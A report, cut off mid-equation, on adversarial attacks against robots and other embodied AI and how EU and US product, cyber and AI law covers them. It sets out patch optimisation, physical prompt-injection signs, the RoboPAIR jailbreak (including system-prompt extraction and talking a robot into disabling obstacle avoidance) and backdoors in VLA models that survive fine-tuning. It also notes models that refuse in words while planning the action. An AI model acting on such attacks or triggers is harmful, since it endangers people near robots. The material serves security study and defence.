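# Adversarial attacks on robots and other embodied AI, and the rules that do and do not cover them

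## Embodied AI and the three bodies of rules that apply to it

Embodied AI means AI systems that sense the physical world and act in it through a machine, such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Examples include a self-driving taxi and a warehouse robot that finds a crate by camera and carries it to a bench. These systems move heavy things near people, so someone who breaks into one, or shows or tells it something misleading, may be able to cause an injury. Whether the law requires anyone to guard against that depends on a few legal concepts, such as "hazard" and "vulnerability", that lawmakers mostly wrote with other problems in mind.

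*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places the technology where two older ones, classical industrial robots and software agents, overlap. Industrial robots of this kind have bodies but little autonomy. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, repeats a program inside a fence, and its engineers know beforehand where it will go. Software agents, such as an assistant that books flights, can pursue a goal over many steps but have no body. Embodied AI has both a body and autonomy. *Embodied AI* acknowledges that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. Some robots are hard to classify, such as a fenced arm that uses a learned vision system to pick parts out of a bin.

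The difference matters for safety because engineers protected people from older machines by knowing where the machines would move. If you can map the path of an arm, you can put a cage or a laser tripwire around it, as Barez (2026), one of Perlo's co-authors, points out in the opinion piece *AI robots can go rogue*. A robot told to clean up a spill in an unfamiliar kitchen works out its plan on the spot, so nobody could have mapped its path beforehand.

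### How many there are

Published statistics classify robots by use and shape, not by the software that runs them. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives the standards body ISO's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A robot can meet that definition whether it runs a fixed program or a neural network. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, including 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China. Most of the 5 million are presumably classical machinery.

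Service robots, which work outside the production line, are more relevant to this report. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. It also reports sales of about 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household devices, which makers increasingly connect to smart-home systems. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry.

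Humanoids are the usual proxy for robots run by learned models, but counts of them differ widely. The federation counts about 7,000 sales in 2025, while Fortune (2026) cites more than 13,000 shipments that year from the research firm Omdia. Part of the gap comes from definitions. The federation's figure covers machines taller than 140 cm and, as The Straits Times reports in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), leaves out consumer and military ones. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three totals: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Shipments are clearly rising, though. Counterpoint Research (2026), the source of the 22,000 figure, reports growth of nearly 300% from a year earlier.

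How the humanoids are used is more informative than how many there are. Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of the shipments in that half-year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, which would be roughly 2,900 and 1,100 machines. Even these may not be fully autonomous, since the federation notes that humanoids currently often need a remote human operator. By the third quarter the growth had moved to parks, shops and other public places, according to Counterpoint data in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Shipments for the year had by then passed 38,000, according to the same article, but factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage. One maker, Agibot, expects to have about 1,000 robots in a single chain of theme parks by the end of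 the year.

That last development makes the question practical. A factory can train its staff and restrict who enters, but a theme park admits anyone with a ticket, including people who want to hold something up in front of the robot to see how it reacts.

### From a command to a movement

Suppose a worker tells a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm to take the blue crate to the packing bench. Cameras and a depth sensor record the scene, a microphone picks up the words, and encoders in the joints measure how far each has turned. The sensors are ordinary hardware, but the software that finds a crate or a person in the camera image is usually a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than rules an engineer wrote.

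A learned model then chooses what the robot does, and two designs are common. In the first, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the images and the instruction and outputs robot movements. Perlo and colleagues describe this as next-token prediction. The software cuts the images and the instruction into small coded units called tokens, and the model computes which tokens should follow. A chatbot continues a text in much the same way, but some of a VLA's tokens stand for movements, such as shifting the gripper two centimetres to the left. (Some newer VLAs instead generate a short stretch of continuous movement at once.) The robot carries out the movement, takes new images and runs the model again. In the second design, a language model acts as planner and picks from routines that engineers wrote by hand, such as driving to the shelf, grasping and releasing. The planner can therefore only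 choose badly among known routines, whereas a VLA can produce a movement nobody listed.

The motion controller turns the chosen movement into commands for the motors, typically hundreds of times a second, and holds speeds and joint angles within limits. On a wheeled robot with an arm this is mostly conventional engineering that specialists can analyse mathematically. One tool that Perlo and colleagues list is the control barrier function. The engineer picks a quantity h that must never fall below zero, for instance the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre, and lets the controller issue only commands for which

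dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the person the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted closing speed shrinks with it, and at h = 0 the robot may not come any closer. The proof is sound, but it takes the distance as given. If that distance comes from a learned detector that has missed the person, the robot can satisfy the inequality perfectly and still hit them. Legged robots depart from this picture at another point too, because the controller that keeps them upright is often itself a neural network that developers trained in simulation.

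The motors then move the arm and the wheels. A separate safety-rated circuit runs alongside this process. On a warehouse robot, it often starts with a laser scanner near the floor that measures the distance to surrounding objects. A safety controller, commonly with two channels that check each other, stops the machine if the readings show anything inside a protective zone, and it can cut the torque to the motors. The circuit bypasses the VLA and does not classify the object as a person or a pallet.

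Engineers can calculate how reliable such a circuit is because manufacturers have measured how often relays and sensors fail. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, a circuit at "performance level d", a common level for robots, has a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour of operation. No comparable figure exists for how often a VLA will misread an unfamiliar scene. A failure rate is also the wrong measure for attacks, because it describes failures that happen by chance, while an attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail.

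The learned parts also come early in the chain, so their errors affect later stages, and a motion controller will carry out a bad plan as precisely as a good one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, traces how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action.

Barez's remedy is to stop relying on the model for safety. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. This is convincing for the warehouse robot, and much of it already exists. It gets harder as robots work closer to people. In Barez's own example, a robot pours boiling water with the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A scanner that measures distance cannot distinguish the two. A care robot that helps someone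 out of bed has to enter the zone, and a humanoid may fall over when it loses power, possibly onto someone. An independent stop is worth having everywhere, but in a home or a hospital it leaves more of the safety to the learned model.

### Three questions and three bodies of law

Product safety law covers whether a machine can injure someone, typically because a guard is missing, a brake wears out or an operator reaches in at the wrong moment. Cybersecurity law covers whether someone can break into a system, and it developed around default passwords, unpatched software and stolen data. AI law, the newest of the three, covers whether a model behaves as it should, including whether its outputs are accurate and whether a human can oversee it. The main EU texts are the Machinery Regulation for product safety, the Cyber Resilience Act for cybersecurity and the AI Act for AI.

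In a warehouse robot, safety engineers look first at the moving parts and the stop circuit, security engineers at the network connection and the update channel, and AI specialists at the VLA. An attack can involve more than one of these areas. Suppose somebody tapes up a printed sign, the model treats its words as an instruction, and the arm strikes a worker. A hostile person has caused an injury through a model error, without breaking into the system. A drafter in any of the three fields could reasonably have assumed that the rules of another field covered this case. It's also possible that two or three sets of rules cover it at once, with different duties. Perlo and colleagues were already complaining in 2025 that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped in a confusing way.

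### How EU product law works

The three EU laws share a method the EU has used for product rules since the 1980s. The legislature writes **essential requirements**, which are binding but general. For example, a law of this kind will state that a machine must not start unexpectedly, and let the manufacturer work out how to prevent this.

The technical detail is in **harmonised standards**. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, committees made up largely of industry experts draft them, and the Commission cites the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that meets a cited standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may prove compliance some other way, but few want the extra work. International standards can also be adopted as harmonised standards. ISO 10218, the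 main safety standard for industrial robots, gives a manufacturer this presumption only through a European edition cited in the Official Journal.

A robot that meets a standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers. If the standard was written for faults such as worn brakes and omits deliberate deception, the presumption does not extend to deception. The essential requirement still binds the manufacturer on deception if its general wording is broad enough to include it. In practice, though, a manufacturer with no standard to follow may do very little.

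A product goes through a **conformity assessment**, the check that it meets the law, before it is sold. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. For most machinery the manufacturer does the assessment itself, and no outsider looks at the robot before it ships. Perlo and colleagues write that notified bodies, the independent organisations authorised to do such checks, test whether machines fulfil the safety requirements, but this is true only of certain categories the law singles out. The category a robot or its parts fall into is therefore worth arguing about, because it can decide whether anyone independent ever examines the learned model.

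After sale, national authorities carry out **market surveillance**. They can demand the technical file, test samples, order a fix, and have a product withdrawn from shops or recalled from its owners. Most products can be sold without official approval, so the system depends heavily on these authorities, and they need people who can tell whether a VLA is sound.

A **delegated act** is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power the legislature gave it in an earlier law, to supplement that law or amend its less central parts. The European Parliament and the Council of member states can block it, but they don't have to negotiate its text as they would for a new law. Because robots change fast, it matters that the Commission can add detailed requirements to a product law years after its adoption, if the legislature granted that power. Until it does, manufacturers are bound only by what the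 law already contains.

### The American pattern

The United States has no general law on machinery and no close equivalent to the CE mark. Congress has instead set up agencies by sector. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers robots in workplaces. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household robots, but it approves nothing in advance and acts mainly after reports of danger. By statute, it must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own rule if the standard would reduce the risk enough and most makers are likely to follow it.

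Both systems thus rely heavily on voluntary standards, but give them different legal effects. In the EU, meeting a cited standard creates a presumption of compliance with a binding requirement. In the US, there is often no binding requirement behind a standard, which gains force when customers write it into contracts, insurers ask about it and courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

Embodied AI fits this pattern well when it resembles something an agency already regulates. Perlo and colleagues point to AV STEP, a federal programme, then still a proposal, under which makers of self-driving vehicles would disclose how they trained their software and where it is meant to operate. They think the programme could extend to other robots, but they can't say which agency would run it for those robots. A humanoid robot that stacks shelves by day and guides customers in the evening, for example,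 has no single obvious regulator.

In the US, lawsuits partly make up for missing agency rules. An injured person can sue the manufacturer under state product liability law, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. EU countries have product liability too, but products there must also meet requirements before they are sold. In the US, a court's judgment may be the first detailed statement of what the manufacturer should have done, and courts have had little occasion to make one for robots run by foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). Barez notes that product liability, warranty and consumer protection law are all untested for these robots, and that it is unclear whether courts would blame the user who gave the command, the company that built the body or the one that trained the model.

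## What counts as an attack on a robot

Methods of making a robot misbehave differ in three ways that matter to the law: whether the attacker gained access to the robot's software, network or cloud account; whether the software worked as its makers built it to; and whether the attacker was an outsider, the robot's own user or a supplier. People call almost all of these methods "hacking".

An intrusion is an attack that gains access to a robot without permission. The intruder might exploit a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth software or log in with a stolen password, and can then send commands as the owner would. The section on cybersecurity law describes flaws of this kind that researchers have disclosed in commercial robots.

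An adversarial input is something placed where a robot will sense it and designed to make the robot's model err. The attacker gains no access to the robot's systems. The camera records the object correctly and the model carries out its calculation with no fault in the code, but the result is still wrong. If the input is written or spoken words that the model treats as an instruction, it is a physical prompt injection.

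In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model does something its makers trained it to refuse. Users are allowed to talk to their robots, so this doesn't involve unauthorized access either.

Model poisoning means tampering with training data or a pre-trained model so that the finished system misbehaves when triggered. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and its trigger can be a word, an object or the position of the robot's arm.

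| Kind of attack | Did the attacker gain access? | Did the software work as built? | Usual attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Yes | Usually not, since it contains a mistake that a programmer can fix | Outsider |
| Adversarial input | No | Yes | Outsider near the robot |
| Physical prompt injection | No | Yes | Outsider near the robot |
| Jailbreak | Only the access every user has | Yes, though the training to refuse failed | User |
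| Model poisoning | Not to the robot, but to the data or model behind it | Yes, with the attacker's changes included | Supplier, or someone who tampers with a supplier's material |

Some attacks don't fit the table well. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a software mistake. The boundary between a jailbreak and a spoken prompt injection depends on who counts as a user. That is fairly clear in a home, but less so in a theme park, where a robot may answer anyone who speaks to it. An attack can also combine two kinds, as when an intruder breaks into the robot's data connection to alter its camera images.

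### Five test cases

The following cases are invented, one for each kind of attack. All end with an injured person so that they differ mainly in method.

- In the Bluetooth takeover, a humanoid greets visitors in a shopping centre. A stranger standing nearby exploits a mistake in its Bluetooth software, takes control and makes it swing an arm into a visitor's face.
- In the case of the printed sign, a delivery robot uses a language model to interpret what it sees on the pavement. Someone tapes a sign to a lamp post telling robots to cross at once, and the robot drives into the road and knocks down a cyclist.
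- The patterned vest defeats a camera that watches the area around a factory robot. A learned model picks out people in the image, and the robot stops when one comes near. A worker puts on a vest without knowing that somebody designed its pattern to fool such models, the camera misses him, and the arm hits him.
- The persuaded home robot belongs to a man who wants to frighten a guest. The maker trained the robot to refuse to hurt people, but the owner presents his request as a scene in a film, and the robot shoves the guest down a step.
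- The poisoned model is a VLA that a small company downloaded from a public website and trained further on its own recordings, to run a packing robot. Somebody had tampered with the model before the download. Months later a blue mug appears on the bench, the arm swings sideways, and a worker's wrist breaks.

### How a pattern becomes a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model might receive an image of a bench and output a movement towards a box. Most small changes to the image, such as a coffee stain on the bench, hardly alter the output. An attacker looks for the unusual change that alters it a lot. Finding it is easiest with a copy of the model. A neural network is one long formula, so the attacker can use calculus to work out, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the model's error. The attacker's program shifts every pixel a little in the direction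 that raises the error, recalculates and repeats. An image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so shifts too small to notice individually can together change the output a lot.

Somebody standing in front of a robot can't change every pixel its camera records but can put up a poster, so the usual physical attack is a patch. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a patch as a change that replaces the original pixels in one region of the image. The change is small only in area, so a patch can be garish.

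The patch also has to work after a printer has dulled its colours, from several distances and angles, and in daylight as well as under a lamp. Attackers deal with this by searching for a pattern that does well on average across such conditions:

δ* = arg max over δ of E[ ‖ f(x ⊕ t(δ)) − a ‖² ].

Here x is a camera image, a is the correct movement, and f gives the movement that the model outputs. The attacker's pattern, δ, can be any pattern of the permitted size. The term t is a random distortion that imitates the effects of printing, distance, angle and lighting, and ⊕ means pasting the distorted pattern into the image. E is the average over many images and distortions, and the attacker chooses the pattern that produces the largest average error. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) gives essentially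 this formula, without the distortion t, for a published attack on VLAs.

Averaging over many images makes an attack more likely to work on new ones. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised misleading signs for a drone choosing a rooftop to land on. A sign tailored to a single image succeeded 84% of the time on the images the attackers had used, but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs optimised over many images succeeded 73% of the time on the images used and 71% of the time on new ones.

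An attacker without a copy of the robot's model can compute the pattern on a similar one and hope that it transfers. This is more likely to work because many developers start from the same few public VLAs. In simulation, Wang and colleagues optimised patches on one set of tasks and tried them on three others. OpenVLA, a widely used public model, normally completed 53% to 73% of those tasks, depending on the set, and at most 10% with any of the patches in view. But patches do not always transfer. On π0, a public VLA that generates continuous movements, two of the three patches they tried left the success rate at 65% or higher, while the third cut it to between 8% and 40%.

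When an ordinary image classifier errs, it produces a wrong label, which a person may notice before it has any effect. A VLA outputs movement commands, and the robot's controller carries them out even when they are wrong. In *ANNIE* (2025), Huang, Wang and colleagues attacked robot arms for which each output consists of four numbers: three for how far the gripper should move along each axis, and one for whether it should open or close. The model may correct a brief error when it processes the next image, but a patch that stays in view distorts that output too, and the arm drifts onto a different path.

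Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why some patches disrupt so many different tasks. The model's internal features for the region with the patch resembled those for the robot's own arm, so the model was apparently computing movements as if the arm were where the patch was.

The controller's limits still apply, so a patch cannot push the arm past its speed cap, but it can send the arm to the wrong place at a permitted speed.

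### Jailbreaks and signs

RoboPAIR, the best-known early experiment on robots, used only wording. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues had one language model write requests for the robot's model. A second model scored how harmful the reply was, and a third scored whether any code in it would run on that robot. The first model received the scores and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

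The researchers tested three systems, with seven harmful tasks for each and five attempts per task. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on every system, while plain requests succeeded in 5, 1 and 3 of 35. Their access varied. They had a full copy of Dolphins, a driving model. For the Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner, they knew the design and the maker's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) but could not change the lower-level software. They could only speak to the Go2, a commercial robot dog. But they first got it to reveal its system prompt and rehearsed the attacks on OpenAI's models.

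The three scores of 35 don't measure the same thing. Dolphins received video clips and wrote plans without driving a vehicle, so its 35 successes are written plans. On the Jackal and the Go2, an attempt counted only if the robot carried out the action, but even then much of the harm lay in the scenario rather than the action itself. The Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking forward a metre and sitting down. In one success, the Jackal inspected the room and then named the most harmful place for a bomb.

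Robey and colleagues take this as a lesson about refusal training. Walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way or there is a bomb on the robot's back, and the model often can't tell. After the robots refused a request, the researchers asked again with fewer details about the purpose, and this worked in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 attempts. The Go2 also obeyed a spoken command to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it. That is worse than any single harmful task, because a user had persuaded the robot to disable a protective function. The persuaded home robot is therefore fairly realistic, at least if the model can control its protective functions.

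The success rates are out of date, since the Go2 ran on what appeared to be GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2024. Later research looked more closely at how a model's words can differ from its actions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that a model may refuse a command in words and still generate the plan that carries it out. Anyone who tests a robot by reading its replies would record that as safe behavior. The survey also says that RoboPAIR and a later method, POEX, require a lot of computation and considerable access to the target. That is a fair description of the automated search, but simply asking the robot again required neither.

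A jailbreak requires someone whose instructions the robot accepts. Burbano and colleagues studied outsiders who can only put up a sign. They assumed that the attacker knows the system prompt and can query the same model beforehand, but has no copy of the model and never touches the vehicle. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model, in three roles: choosing where a drone should land, deciding what a car should do next, and helping a drone find a particular car. In tests on new still images, which measured the models' text answers rather than vehicle movements, signs produced the attacker's chosen answer 71%, 82% and 91% of the time with GPT-4o, and 52%, 51% and 67% of the time with InternVL. The 51% overstates the signs' effect, because InternVL gave the same answer in that role 33% of the time with no sign present.

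Some of the successful attacks might also have fooled a person. In the search task, the attackers put the name of a police department on a civilian car, and the model mistook it for the police car.

A further test had the drone fly in a simulator. It always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there marked that roof as safe.

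In the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed their signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car while a second car blocked the way. GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the car in front, and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. The printed signs, lighting and camera were real, but the percentages measure how often the models ordered the car to proceed when shown photographs, not how often it collided with anything.

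One explanation that GPT-4o generated included a statement that the car could hit something if it moved forward, followed by the conclusion, based on the sign, that moving was safe. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new images to its better text recognition. If they are right, this weakness may not shrink as models improve, because a robot that reads better will also read the attacker's sign better.

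Whether a sign works depends partly on its wording and colours. Two handmade signs telling a car to go on failed, but one of them worked after its colours were changed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 73%. In the printed-sign case, this suggests that a prepared attacker would often succeed, while someone improvising with a marker pen would often fail.

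### Altered images and printed patches

Most experiments with patches count a failed task as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues object that a robot that stalls or drops something has not necessarily endangered anyone. They derived limits on distance, speed and contact from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and counted an attack as successful only if the robot broke one of these limits.

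The Annie attack slightly alters a robot's camera images. For each frame, a separately trained model selects a direction in which to push the arm, and the attack alters the image to produce that movement. The researchers tested it on a simulated Franka arm performing nine tasks, such as cutting an apple with a knife, with 20 attacked runs of each task. On average, the attack succeeded in 66% of runs against one control model, Baku, and 50% against another, ACT. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from 10% to 100%. Three of the nine tasks tested only for collisions with objects, so a successful attack did not always mean danger to a person.

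An attack can succeed by altering only some of the images. In one scenario, an adaptive version changed about one frame in three and succeeded every time.

These figures depend on a powerful attacker. In most tests the attacker had a full copy of the model. When the researchers used a substitute model instead, success against ACT fell from 50% to 10%. The attacker must also change the images after the camera takes them, through a rigged camera, the robot's memory or the network connection to a cloud server. Annie therefore combines an adversarial input with an intrusion or a dishonest supplier, and somebody with only a poster could not carry it out.

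Huang and colleagues also ran a physical test with a UR3 arm holding a knife. They applied the attack to recorded images, then replayed the resulting movements on the robot. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned towards a nearby person and approached them. This shows that a real arm will carry out such movements, but a replay cannot show whether the attack would work while the robot responds to new images.

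The most direct physical evidence that an attacker can disrupt a robot without gaining access to it comes from Wang and colleagues. They told a WidowX arm running OpenVLA to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials normally and in 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in the camera's view. However, the arm failed at a harmless task, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a patch can steer an arm into a person.

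The patch results support the patterned vest only by analogy, because the patches disrupted a model that controls an arm, whereas the vest has to hide a worker from a detector while the worker bends, turns and walks. Wang and colleagues cite others who have used textured objects, projected light and lasers instead of flat patches.

### Poisoned models

A company that downloads a public VLA normally fine-tunes it, which means training it further on recordings of the company's own robot and tasks. This used to offer some accidental protection against backdoors. *BadVLA* (2025) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a VLA, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data erased much of that backdoor's effect.

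Researchers built a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning of a vision-language-action model (VLA). They first measured which parts of the model change during fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces the movements. They therefore trained the backdoor only into the stable parts, using ordinary objects such as a blue mug as triggers, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data as a customer would. The attacker controls the model before its release but has no access afterwards.

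In simulation, the backdoor remained largely effective. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 95.6% of attempts without the trigger and in 2.0% with it. A company that tested its robot without the mug on the table would not detect the backdoor.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a physical Franka arm with three kinds of tabletop task, such as putting an object into a box. They report an attack success rate of 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA. The rate is the share of the robot's normal success that is lost when the trigger is present, reduced if the robot also performs worse without the trigger. It doesn't distinguish an arm that freezes from one that swings violently. The poisoned-model case is therefore realistic in how the backdoor reaches the company's robot and stays there, but this experiment did not measure whether a backdoor could cause the sideways swing that breaks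 a wrist.

*TrapVLA* (2026) moves towards that kind of control, with text triggers that each set off a particular failure. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the arm's starting position, so nobody has to bring an object or say anything to set it off. A backdoor can also come from a supplier other than the company that made the model. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-ons that developers use to adapt a language model, in this case to robot control.

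In October 2026, Koetsier reported in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, from the robotics conference IROS, that a "hacked robot" had attacked a "human" hand with a knife after hearing a single word. The experiment comes from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025). The poisoned robot was an arm on a wheeled base, not a humanoid, the knife and the hand were toys, and nobody broke into any system.

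*MuTRAP* describes an attack that poisons a robot's planner. Robot makers often leave the planner's large language model unchanged on a central server and train only a small set of extra parameters for each robot's job. The attacker supplies the data for this training or does the training. If a request later contains a certain nonsense word, the planner adds steps such as picking up a knife and cutting a hand. Inspecting the large language model would not reveal the attack, because only the extra parameters have been altered.

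Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models with two triggers each, and the models produced the full harmful plan for between 97.3% and 100% of requests containing a trigger. These rates count plans written by language models, although Koetsier describes the result as a near-100% success rate "across various robot models". Al Nahian and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot, but their web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, has one video of it executing a harmful plan and one of it executing a normal plan.

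Someone also has to get the trigger word into the request, and a poorly designed backdoor may be discovered. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave a model ten hand-picked triggers, up to 71.6% of unrelated words also set off the harmful plan, which even casual testing would reveal. With triggers chosen by their optimisation method, this fell to 2.5%.

### Defences, and attackers who adapt

In image recognition, many defences looked good until attackers took them into account. Testing a defence only against old attacks is therefore a weak test, and few defences for robots have been tested against anything else.

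Wang and colleagues did include attackers who adapt. Their defence uses the fact that a patch can fool the camera but can't move the arm. It compares the arm's actual position, measured by encoders in the joints, with the position inferred from the model's own image features. If the two differ too much, the defence raises an alarm and blocks out the suspicious parts of the image.

On the WidowX arm, the defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence. In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from at most 10% to between 40% and 75%, depending on the attack and the tasks. This is close to the model's success rate with no attack, which was between 53% and 78%.

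Defences that look only at the image did much worse against one of the attacks, which adds a second, natural-looking robot arm to the scene. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, four of the five older detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.53 with OpenVLA, while the new defence scored 0.97. The older methods mostly look for visual oddities, and the added arm looks normal.

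In the first adaptive test, the researchers required the patch to leave the image features of the arm intact. In the second, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and optimised the patch to avoid setting it off. In both tests, patches stayed effective only if they broke the new condition, and otherwise did little more damage than random noise. These results are encouraging, but both tests ran in simulation, on one model and one set of tasks, and the defence's designers also designed the attacks.

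Wang and colleagues also state that their method can't stop an attack that changes how the model perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm, because such an attack produces no disagreement to detect. The patterned vest works this way, since it interferes with the detection of a person.

One defense, SARF, uses adversarial examples to retrain the part of the model that processes images, but this may not help against unfamiliar attacks. Another, CertVLA, provides a certified guarantee by repeatedly masking parts of the image and checking that the resulting movements agree. This requires running the model several times, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly. Rejecting abrupt movements would take less computation. Huang and colleagues note that limits on motor speed or acceleration could counter a jerky attack, but their attack on ACT left the arm moving almost as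 smoothly as before.

Defences against malicious signs and jailbreaks are even less developed. For signs, Burbano and colleagues suggest three directions for future work: filters that recognise injected text, training that discourages models from following it, and defences with mathematical guarantees. A delivery robot has to obey some signs, so a filter that deleted all text from the image would remove "road closed" along with the attacker's message. The filter would have to distinguish text written by people entitled to give the robot orders from other text. For jailbreaks, Robey and colleagues call for filters designed around physical safety, and note that chatbot defences often work only against the attack they were built for.

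Attackers who poison models have adapted to defences. Fine-tuning weakened BadVLA, so Zhou and colleagues put their backdoor where fine-tuning changes little. *State Backdoor* survived both defences tested, image compression and fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of the network and then retrains it. Image compression's failure is unsurprising because the trigger is the position of the arm, which compression doesn't change. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers should weaken scanners that search for a single dominant one, but they didn't test any scanner against it.

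## What machine safety rules require when the harm is deliberate

Machine safety work begins with a list of hazards. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the consolidated text of the EU's Machinery Regulation, defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". Swinging arms and hot surfaces are hazards. The manufacturer then estimates the risk from each hazard, meaning how likely and how severe an injury would be, and reduces that risk by changing the design or adding protection.

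A threat is a person or group who may try to cause harm. A worn brake fails at a random moment, but an attacker can look for the weak point and wait until someone is standing next to a robot arm. The Finnish research centre VTT captures this difference by defining an attack as an assault that derives from "an intelligent threat".

The legal definition of a hazard does not exclude deliberate harm. The humanoid's arm in the Bluetooth takeover is a potential source of injury no matter who moves it. The probability of deliberate harm is harder to estimate, because manufacturers rely on records of faults and accidents and on how people usually behave around machines, and none of this shows how likely a stranger is to attack a particular robot.

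CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the European standard EN 50742, treats the probability of malicious use as unpredictable and assesses attacks only by their effect on the functions that keep people safe. It also states, "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards." This is plausible for a packaging machine, whose blade is dangerous with or without an attack, but less so for a general-purpose robot. A manufacturer listing the hazards of a humanoid that greets shoppers would probably leave out knives, but an intruder could make the robot pick one up from a kitchenware display. One could argue that swinging a held object was always a hazard of a machine with hands, but a manufacturer who accepts this has to list everything the robot can do, which goes far beyond its intended tasks.

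### Foreseeable misuse and sabotage

Manufacturers must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Regulation defines as use that departs from the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This covers deliberate acts as well as mistakes; a typical example is a worker who props open a guard because it slows him down, though he doesn't want to hurt anyone.

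It is less clear whether misuse includes sabotage, but sabotage by outsiders probably falls outside it. The definition covers only *use*, and a person who tapes a sign to a lamp post isn't using the delivery robot in any ordinary sense. The Regulation also mentions malicious attempts by third parties in a separate provision, which would be largely redundant if misuse already included them. The manufacturer's duty to guard against such sabotage therefore probably comes mainly from that provision. The main argument for counting sabotage as misuse is that the definition makes no exception for bad motives, and some malice is very predictable. For example, a visitor will eventually try to trip a robot that walks around a theme park.

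The persuaded home robot is different because the attacker is its owner, who is certainly using it. The Regulation requires manufacturers to design machinery so as to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. The robot's maker might reply that nobody expects a chainsaw manufacturer to stop an owner from attacking a guest. But a chainsaw has no means of recognising an attack, whereas this robot had one and it failed. The maker also trained the robot to refuse requests to hurt people, so it can hardly claim that it did not foresee them. (Whether the Machinery Regulation applies to a home robot at all is a separate problem, discussed at the end of this section.)

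### What a failure rate leaves out

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the factory robot in the patterned-vest case has a stop function rated below one dangerous failure per million hours, which is the upper limit for performance level d. In 2,000 hours, about a year of single-shift work, the expected number of dangerous failures is below

2,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.002.

A company with 500 such robots should therefore see less than one dangerous failure a year on average.

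Now suppose that a printed pattern defeats the robot's camera in 8 of 10 attempts. This figure has no hours in it, because the pattern works whenever an attacker chooses to use it. The expected number of failures from both causes is

λT + np,

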